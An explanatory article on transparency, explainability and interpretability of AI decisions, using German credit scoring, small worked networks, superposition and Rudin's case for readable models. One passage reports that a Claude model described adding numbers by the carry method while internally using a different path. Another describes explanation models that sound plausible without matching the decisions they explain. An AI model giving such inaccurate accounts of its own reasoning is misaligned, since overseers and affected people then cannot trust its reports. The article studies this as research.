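# Transparency, explainability and interpretability of AI decisions, and how neural-network opacity hinders debugging, audit and trust

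## What the three words mean

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are properties that people ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to know what a system is, how it works and why it produced a given result. Demand for them has grown with the spread of neural networks, models whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values that an automatic training process sets, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Even the engineers who build a network usually cannot say how it gets from an input to an output. Faults are therefore hard to find, and auditors and users have little evidence for judging how far to rely on the network. Regulators, companies and researchers ask for all three properties, often as if the words were synonyms.

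A German bank refused credit to a customer in Baden-Württemberg and wrote that the information relevant to the refusal was a trade secret. The German consumer federation vzbv quoted the letter in *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025). It was one of 61 reports sent in by borrowers, 46 of which contained no reason for the refusal. Volunteers' reports cannot show how common the experience is, so vzbv also commissioned a representative telephone survey of 7,197 adults. Of the 101 who had been refused a loan or instalment purchase in the previous two years, 40% said they got no reason, and another 24% said they got one they could not follow. With so few people, the true shares could be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

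Suppose that a model made the decision in Baden-Württemberg. Transparency means telling the customer that a model scored her application, who built it, what data it learned from, how well it did in tests, and which person or department is responsible for the result. The bank could supply all of that without anyone understanding the model's arithmetic. Interpretability requires the model itself to work in steps that a person could follow from the application form to the score. Explainability requires an account of this one refusal in terms the customer understands, for instance that three recent instalment loans counted against her. The bank could take that account directly from an interpretable model, or use a second program to produce one for a model that nobody can follow. If the bank bought the model from a software firm, the firm (the developer) and the bank (the deployer) each hold part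 of the information she wants.

### Competing definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all three words in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to put the system into use, and when. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached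 a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, but the changes the White House requested in July 2025 do not concern these definitions.

NIST's sense of "interpretability" comes from experimental psychology. In the NIST report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argued that people form two kinds of mental picture of a model's output. An explanation describes how the model produced the output, while an interpretation describes what the output means in terms of the reader's goals and background knowledge. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

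Broniatowski treats a rejected rental application the same way. The model there is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will be a good tenant:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

The *x*'s are facts about the applicant, such as the length of her rental history. Training sets the weights *w*, one for each fact, and the constant *b*. Someone can explain the rejection by entering the applicant's values, calculating *p* and observing that it falls below the cut-off. Interpreting the rejection means pointing out that she has no rental history and therefore looks like a risk, so she also learns what to do about it.

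Many machine-learning researchers use the words differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a widely used survey, defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers whatever a model or its makers do to clarify its workings. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In this usage, the short equation makes the rental model interpretable, and the sentence about the missing rental history is an explanation. NIST's labels are nearly the reverse. The difference matters because a bank could buy a network that no one can follow, attach a plain-language summary to each refusal, and claim interpretability in NIST's sense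 even though the network has none in the researchers' sense.

Other sources define the words differently. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper with lessons from Canadian industry, uses "interpretability" for "how" questions and "explainability" for "why" questions, while NIST does the reverse. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that transparency should mean that people without a technical background can access and understand a system's internal mechanisms. Hardly any neural network could meet that standard, and NIST's definition does not require it. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, ten in industry and five at universities. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable. Ten said that interpretability concerns the model's internals,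 and ten said that explainability concerns an account of its output, regardless of what happens inside. Usage varied more among the researchers than among the practitioners. Fifteen interviews are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also found the terminology in the literature still inconsistent in October 2026.

Since no usage is settled, the only remedy is to choose one and keep to it. From here on, the words have these meanings:

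- Transparency is the availability of information about an AI system: what it is, how its developer built and tested it, where deployers use it and who answers for it.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself gets from input to output.
- Explainability is the ability to give an understandable account of a model's decision, whether or not anyone can follow the model itself.
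- Opacity is the lack of any of these. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose working they do not understand.

The first meaning is close to NIST's. The second and third follow the machine-learning sense, partly because it distinguishes a readable model from a readable letter, and a lender has to obtain each separately.

### Lipton's analysis

"Following" a model can itself mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without saying in what respect, and proposed a classification that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later adopted in part. Its first group contains properties that let people see how a model works: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Lipton calls this group "transparency", which corresponds to interpretability as defined above.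 The second group contains explanations that come after the fact.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. One example is the score that Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, introduced in March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 and has twelve criteria, each with a fixed scale of points, which mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists. The maximum points for all twelve add up to 999. Suppose an applicant has the maximum on all but five criteria. She took out three instalment loans in the past year (0 points instead of 66), they are still open (0 instead of 19), the longest has more than six years to run (0 instead of 61), companies outside banking made more than three enquiries about her (0 instead of 99), and she has no mortgage (0 instead of 55). She loses 300 points and scores 699, which is in the "acceptable"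 class (642 to 708). With no more than one such enquiry, she would have scored 798, which is in the top class (776 and above). SCHUFA promotes the score on the ground that anyone can do this sum.

Lipton allows for two versions of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the model and another that depends on the length of the calculation for a single case. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, each answer leading to the next question. A full tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep has more than a million endpoints, but any one applicant passes through only twenty questions. A clerk could therefore check an applicant's case in minutes without ever taking in the whole model.

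How much time is "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but human patience varies much less than the size of models. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, including linear models. A linear model simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but with 100,000 inputs, no one could work through it or hold it in mind. Using a linear model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone can follow it. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of such sums and applies a nonlinear function to the results between layers. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A tiny network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has eleven weights, counting the constants. A person with a calculator could run it, but the networks in commercial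 use are far too large for that.

Decomposability is the property that each part of a model (input, weight, calculation) has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which a doctor would immediately understand. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs lacks this property, even if its arithmetic is short. Weights that look meaningful can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, vaccination can act as a proxy for vulnerability, and a careless reader would conclude that the vaccine causes flu. SCHUFA's table has a milder version of this problem. It is perfectly simulatable, but nothing in it explains why a mortgage,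 which is a large debt, should earn an applicant 55 points.

A neural network can have more of this property than a linear model. Lipton observes that a linear model often needs inputs that specialists engineer by hand to match a network's accuracy, and these may mean nothing to anyone else. A network tends to work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least its inputs remain recognisable.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data no one has seen yet. This gives some assurance to a lender that retrains its model every month without close supervision. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, lacked this kind of guarantee, and that researchers did not understand why its procedures worked so well. Lipton also pointed out that humans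 have none of the three properties.

People do offer post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a decision produced after the fact, by a separate method or in the decision-maker's own words. A loan officer's reasons may come from a different mental process than the one that made the decision. Lipton lists several forms for machines: text, pictures of what a model has learned, explanations of what mattered in a single case, and comparison with similar cases. For example, a program might support its diagnosis of a malignant tumour by showing other tumours that it treats as similar, and a lender could do the same with past borrowers. A very common form is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. On a photograph, it might shade the pixels that mattered most; on the loan application, it might attribute most of the refusal to recent enquiries.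 Post hoc explanation lets the developer keep an opaque model and lose no accuracy, but the explanation is separate from the decision and may not agree with it.

### How the properties come apart

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Hohensinner and colleagues put the number of weights at one trillion. Reading one per second would take more than 31,000 years and teach the reader very little, because single weights in such a network rarely mean anything on their own. Publishing the weights makes the model more transparent but not interpretable. It does let outside researchers study the internals through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network's parts represent and compute. The transparency is also incomplete because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, the weights do not reveal the training data,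 so a developer can release the weights without disclosing the data.

A simple model can also be secret. SCHUFA says it uses two methods for credit scoring, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting (which adds up the results of many small decision trees), and that it has disclosed its procedures to the data protection authority. But Vogt (2026) recalled in *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* that how the score came about remained a closely guarded secret from the public for years. When SCHUFA introduced its new score, it cut the number of criteria from about 100 to twelve and published the table of points. Only publishing the table was a matter of transparency, because an unpublished table would be just as interpretable but of no use to an applicant.

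The table still covers only part of what the bureau sells. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports findings by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages, and that some of these are more complex than the public one. SCHUFA denied being less transparent than it claimed, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

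The remaining case is an explanation that reads well but is false. Lipton describes a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and a second model puts the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to produce explanations like those human players had given. This training did not reward it for matching how the first model actually chose its actions, so its explanations could be plausible without describing those decisions.

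Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and a reader can't tell the difference from the text alone. Suppose the bank's letter gives the customer's income as the reason for refusing her. If the model would have refused her at any income because of her recent enquiries, the letter is unfaithful, however clear it is. The customer can't check this herself, because it requires access to the model to raise the income on the form and run it again. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say an explanation must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. The practitioners and researchers whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed named faithfulness and simplicity as the main requirements of a useful explanation. These requirements can conflict, since a faithful account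 of a complicated process may not be simple.

Lipton warns that a company that adjusts its explanations until people are satisfied may end up, on purpose or not, with ones that are persuasive but misleading. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where attributing decisions to virtues such as "leadership" has disguised racial or gender discrimination. Similarly, a lender that judges its refusal letters by the number of complaints has an incentive to send a soothing letter instead of an accurate one that reveals a bad reason.

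### Trust, trustworthiness and who needs what

Trust is an attitude people take towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that doesn't depend on that attitude. According to NIST, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability, which roughly mean that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it, as the basis for the other characteristics. Transparency helps people check for the other characteristics, which are hard to judge in an opaque system, but a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair.

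The useful goal, then, is warranted trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the task. A bank clerk who follows a model's wrong recommendation relies on it too much, and one who ignores a sound recommendation relies on it too little. NIST writes that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding, but this is not quite right, because good information about a bad system ought to reduce confidence.

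Lipton argues that trusting a model can require more than a good test result because what training rewards can differ from what people want. A model that forecasts crime may predict well and still carry over racial bias from its data, and police who act on the forecasts may add to the bias by over-policing the same neighbourhoods. Measuring accuracy on past records would reveal neither problem. Two other definitions of trust give less reason to want interpretability. If trust is only confidence that a model will be accurate, enough evidence of accuracy justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease with a model one understands, it may serve no purpose.

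A related worry is that a model may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background. Such a classifier would score well on test photographs that also showed wolves in snow and dogs elsewhere.

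Lipton also considers trust as the willingness to hand over control. For this kind of trust, it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control makes decisions no worse if the model's mistakes fall where people also go wrong, but there is a reason to keep a person making the decisions if the model fails on cases that any clerk would get right.

The information needed to justify trust depends on who is asking, so Broniatowski wants designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" A developer looking for a fault needs detail about the mechanism, down to individual weights and activations if possible, and has the training to use it. Most other people would find this detail confusing.

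An auditor needs evidence that does not rest on the developer's word, and how much the auditor can get depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers records of how people built and used the system, and an auditor may have it with or without the other two.

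The deployer, in this case the bank, has less use for the model's internals. It needs to know what the developer tested the model for, on what kind of applicants, where it tends to fail and who is accountable when it does. Its staff also need a way to tell when to overrule the model.

The customer needs a specific, true reason that she can act on or dispute. European and American law gives her some claim to one. According to Lipton, an explanation meant to support a challenge must present clear reasoning from statements that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. Telling her that the information is a trade secret meets neither condition.

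Human review of an automated decision does not necessarily help. One applicant who wrote to vzbv had a regular income and no debts, but an automated process had declined their credit card application. The applicant requested the human review offered in the refusal notice. The bank refused again without giving reasons and sent the applicant to a branch, which also refused and told the applicant to direct any further questions to the branch.

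A published score does not fully explain a lender's decision either. The applicant with 699 points can check every one of them, but mobiFlip reports, citing SCHUFA, that the lender makes the decision and also weighs other things, such as income. She still has to ask the bank why it refused her.

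## Why a trained neural network is hard to understand

If a bank uses a neural network to assess applications, its engineers may not be able to explain why it refused one. They can look up every number in the network, but nobody wrote a rule that links those numbers to a refusal, and working out the rule afterwards is a research problem.

### A network small enough to follow

Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. A lender might use it to pick out applications that need a second look. *x*₁ is 1 if the applicant declares an existing loan, and *x*₂ is 1 if the credit bureau has one on record. Between input and output are two hidden units:

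*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. The function max(0, …), called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It is a common choice for the nonlinear step between layers.

| *x*₁ (form) | *x*₂ (bureau) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

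The output is 1 exactly when the form and the bureau disagree. Hidden unit *h*₁ counts how many of the two sources report a loan, and *h*₂ responds only when both do. Neither unit detects disagreement by itself, and the network does so only by combining them at the output. Someone who examined *h*₁ alone would conclude that the network counts debts.

The network would give the same four answers with different weights, such that *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂. A clerk could interpret each hidden unit in this version. For example, *h*₂ picks out loans that the applicant failed to declare. So knowing a network's output for every possible input doesn't reveal how it computes those outputs, even when there are only four possible inputs.

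### How training sets the weights

A programmer could have chosen those weights by hand. In practice an algorithm finds them, and Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers fix the number of units and the connections between them, give the weights random starting values, and supply examples with the right answers. A loss function measures how wrong an output is, for instance by squaring the difference between the output and the right answer. The algorithm then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

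new *w* = old *w* − *ε* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

In this method, called gradient descent, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss *L* changes with the weight *w*, and the learning rate *ε* sets the size of the step.

Suppose the first loan network starts with output weights of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2, and training adjusts only those two. When both sources report a loan, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but it should be 0. The derivative for each weight is twice the error times the activation of its unit, which gives 4 for the weight on *h*₁ and 2 for the weight on *h*₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and −1.2, and the output for this case becomes 0.6 × 2 − 1.2 = 0. But when only the form mentions a loan, the output falls from the correct value of 1 to 0.6. Correcting that raises the first weight to 0.68, which raises the output for the earlier case to 0.16. After many rounds, the weights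 settle near 1 and −2.

The programmer wrote the update formula and chose the examples, but the rule "flag disagreements" appears nowhere in the program. Before anyone uses the network, researchers test it on examples that were not used in training. If it does badly, they change the settings and train it again. No step requires anyone to know what rule the network follows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude language models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

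### What size adds

A patient reader can follow the loan network, even though it is nonlinear, gradient descent set its weights, and nobody labelled its hidden units. Commercial networks are harder to follow because they are much larger. Nobody could read all the weights of a model like Kimi K2 in a lifetime, and reading them would not reveal the rule the model follows.

As a network of ReLU units grows, the difficulty of understanding it grows faster than the time needed to read it. For any one input, each unit is either off (its value is zero) or on, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. In the loan network, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ when only *h*₁ is on and 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ when both are on. A single layer of 100 units fed by 100 inputs can have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, about 10³⁰, each with its own formula. An engineer can always write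 down the formula that applied to one customer, but it may not hold for the next customer, whose slightly different income switches a few units on or off.

### One unit, several concepts

A shortcut that sometimes works is to ignore the weights and find out what each unit responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes units in an image classifier that respond to curves and little else, but reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single unit might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, which need not mean that training went wrong.

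Neuroscientists found the same thing in brains. In the theory of distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This is more plausible than the idea that one cell stands for one person, which began as a joke about a "grandmother cell". Experimenters later found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

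A network can even hold more concepts than it has units, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Each concept has a direction, meaning a list of how much it adds to each unit's activation, and the activations for a given input are the sum of the directions of all the concepts present in it. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing three colours in two units:

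red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2)

The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. All three colours affect the first unit, so its value alone is often not enough to identify the colour present. For instance, a value of −½ could come from pure green or pure blue.

To read a colour back, the network can multiply the two activations by each colour's direction and add up the results. Pure red gives 1 for red and −½ each for green and blue. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving only red. Equal amounts of red and green give ½, ½ and −1, so the readout returns the right two colours at half strength. The scheme fails when all three colours are present. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) both produce the activations (1/3,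 0). White produces (0, 0), the same as black.

Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. Real inputs often meet this condition. A sentence, for example, concerns very few of the things a language model has learned about. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training tiny networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present together, the network gave each of the two most important concepts its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four concepts as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair represented by opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

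Larger networks have room for far more directions. A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many concepts can be active before this kind of readout mixes them up. With well-spread directions, the limit is on the order of the square root of the number of units, so perhaps a hundred in a layer of 10,000. The limit is much higher if occasional mix-ups are acceptable.

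These results come from simplified models, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite later work on real language models in which sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding such directions, split activations into concepts that people could recognise. They also cite findings that some concepts have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so a list of directions would be incomplete. An engineer looking into a credit refusal can't identify the reason from a strongly active unit, because the unit may be responding to recent enquiries or to something about the applicant's address that happens to share it.

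### What disclosure can cure

The customer and the engineer both lack a full understanding of the model, but for different reasons. Most philosophers start from Humphreys's 2009 definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a particular time if she doesn't know everything about it that matters for knowledge. A model can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews later distinctions, beginning with Burrell's (2016) three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the system's scale and complexity.

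When a system is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. The bank that called its reasons a trade secret may be in the same position. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity": the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to, but the person affected cannot make it do so.

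When people lack the technical knowledge to understand a system, disclosure helps only if they also have access to expertise. Most borrowers couldn't understand source code, but a consumer federation could hire someone to read it.

A trained neural network is so complex that it remains opaque even when everything about it, including its weights, is public. Müller calls this opacity "standard" because it is what people usually mean by a black box. It affects the developer's own experts as much as the customer. Complexity doesn't justify secrecy, since a developer's claim that nobody could understand the model anyway is no reason to keep it from people who want to try.

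Müller's third kind, "deep opacity", is a different problem, which concerns what a collection of data might reveal. If the bank publishes its loan records without names, someone might still identify a borrower with a rare nationality by combining the records with another dataset. No expert can predict what future methods and datasets will reveal, so the bank cannot honestly promise anonymity and the borrower cannot give informed consent. Disclosure makes this worse because publishing the records exposes her. The remedies Müller discusses reduce what the data contain. For example, a survey can have half its respondents, chosen by coin toss, answer at random, which leaves the totals usable and makes any single answer uninformative.

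Complexity can make a network opaque in two ways. In 2022, Boge separated how a network learns from what it has learned, and Stein and Raidl similarly distinguish "learning opacity" from "prediction opacity". Either can occur without the other. Someone who received only the finished loan network could work out its rule without knowing how training went. The bank could also keep a complete log of how a large network's weights changed and still not know which facts about borrowers the network used.

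### Why the learning process resists explanation

The developer of a neural network has the exact starting weights, the data and the program, and can run the whole training process again. Meteorologists never have such exact measurements of the atmosphere. Stein and Raidl argue that learning is still opaque, because training has three properties that make natural systems such as weather and animal populations hard to understand.

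One difficulty is sensitivity to the starting point. A formula from population biology, *x*ₙ₊₁ = 4*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), illustrates this by calculating the size of each generation from the size of the last. Starting from 0.51, the tenth generation is 0.53049. Starting from 0.52, it is 0.99577. In neural networks, the evidence is more about how the random starting weights are drawn than about their exact values. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that two methods that differed only in the range of weights they drew from could lead to test errors as much as 12 percentage points apart. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that the same network learned its task with one method and failed to learn with another.

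Training also involves feedback. In the loan network described earlier, correcting one case changed the weights, which altered the correction that the next case needed. In a large network, how each weight changes depends on all the others. Theorists therefore struggle to find a usable formula for how training will unfold, so researchers run experiments instead. These experiments have the usual weaknesses of statistical work, such as designs that favour the result the researchers hope for, and some findings have not replicated.

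The result of training also depends on the data and the order in which they arrive. Bengio and colleagues showed in 2009 that how well a network learned to classify shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it first trained on easy shapes such as squares and circles. In 2017, Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After training on the altered image, a network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

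Stein and Raidl conclude from this that some opacity may be irreducible, since removing these properties would change how networks learn. Their argument is convincing that even an expert with full access can't roughly predict what a change of settings or data will do, which matters to a bank that retrains its model every month. It is weaker support for the claim that nobody can understand the trained network. Most of the experiments are from 2009 to 2019 and used classifiers much smaller than today's networks. The weights also stay fixed once training stops, so researchers can study them for as long as they like. Stein and Raidl suspect that trying to reduce opacity other than by building interpretable models from the start might be a "pipe dream", but their evidence about training does not establish that.

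### Are people any easier to understand?

A common reply is that human brains are opaque too, yet nobody asks to read a loan officer's neurons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems, and worried that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and sometimes to themselves. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that algorithms trouble people more than judges or doctors do because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

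Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in order to reject it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. The first premise is plausible if transparency means being able to inspect the mechanism behind a decision. The second is much harder to accept, because two equally opaque decision-makers might both need to improve. It also leaves out the fact that people ask each other for reasons rather than brain scans.

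Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank refused her a loan wants a justification, not just a causal explanation. If a loan officer tells her that three recent instalment loans counted against her, she can dispute the number, and a supervisor can check whether the bank's policy treats such loans that way. The officer has also made a commitment, and will have to explain the decision if the next applicant has three recent loans and is approved. The officer can give such a justification, and be held to it, without knowing what mental process led to the decision.

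A stated reason for a decision isn't evidence that it caused the decision. A loan officer who rejected an applicant because of her surname can still cite her loans. Language models can also give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the answer, but a credit refusal has no such independent check. A customer who is worried about discrimination needs to know what caused the refusal, not just a plausible reason for it.

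The network is easier to test for this than the officer. The bank can change the surname on the application, run the model again and compare the results, whereas an officer who has already seen the file can't judge it afresh. But a bank may employ many officers with different prejudices while sending every application through one model, so a single hidden fault can affect every applicant. That is one reason to hold the model to a higher standard than any one officer. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms, though only for two kinds of situation.

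How much justification people owe each other depends on the stakes, and Müller would apply the same standard to decisions made with AI. He expects the justification to come from the people who use the system, because giving it would take a degree of moral autonomy that nobody currently attributes to the system itself. A clerk who refuses a loan because of a score has to be able to explain why the refusal was right, beyond saying that the system decided.

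## The case for models that people can read

A clerk can justify a refusal more easily if the model behind it is short enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use such models for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail, medical treatment or credit. She objected to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and building a simpler one to explain it.

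Her central argument is that an explanation model is either a sufficient replacement for the black box or sometimes wrong. If it always agreed with the black box, the organisation could use it to make the decisions instead. If it agrees in only 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and customers can't tell whether theirs is one of them. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the decision. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) restates the point, arguing that if an explanation model is completely faithful, the original was an interpretable model all along.

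An explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use, with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record.

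The dilemma is a weaker objection to narrower explanations. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be true of one application without describing the rest of the model. Rudin replies that officials often know things that are not in the database and need to see how to combine them with the score. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges have to account for the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. They would see the omission immediately in a model they could read.

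She doesn't ask for readable models everywhere. Machine learning developed around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out, and a wrong answer in those tasks does little harm.

### Scorecards, trees and curves

Rudin's example scorecard estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. It adds 1 point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, 1 for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and 1 for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts 1 point for being 40 or older.

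| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Take a man released at 22 with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. He scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which means a risk of 88.1%. With the same record he would score 2 at the age of 30 (73.1%) and 1 at the age of 40 (50%). The percentages fit the formula of the rental model described earlier, with whole numbers as weights and a constant of −1:

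risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

The man's lawyer can see that the ordinance arrest alone raised the estimate from 73.1% to 88.1%, and can argue that it shouldn't count.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points. It searches for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average loss + *λ* × (number of facts with non-zero points)

Here *λ* is the penalty for each extra fact. If the loss were the error rate and *λ* were 0.01, a fact would have to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. With 20 candidate facts there are 21²⁰ possible scorecards, about 3 × 10²⁶, so the algorithm needs mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to lose accuracy. Doctors have long written scorecards by hand, though one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build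 one that way.

A short decision tree can do a similar job. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
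- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On those records, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. But the comparison with COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and people could probably follow it too if its owner published it.

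A generalized additive model allows more detail. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights:

prediction = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The arrest scorecard is a crude example. Its "curve" for age is a staircase, at 1 up to age 24, 0 from 25 to 39 and −1 from 40. A lender could print a finer curve for each input and read off how much an applicant's income added to her score. For a yes-or-no question, the same formula that the scorecard uses converts the total into a probability.

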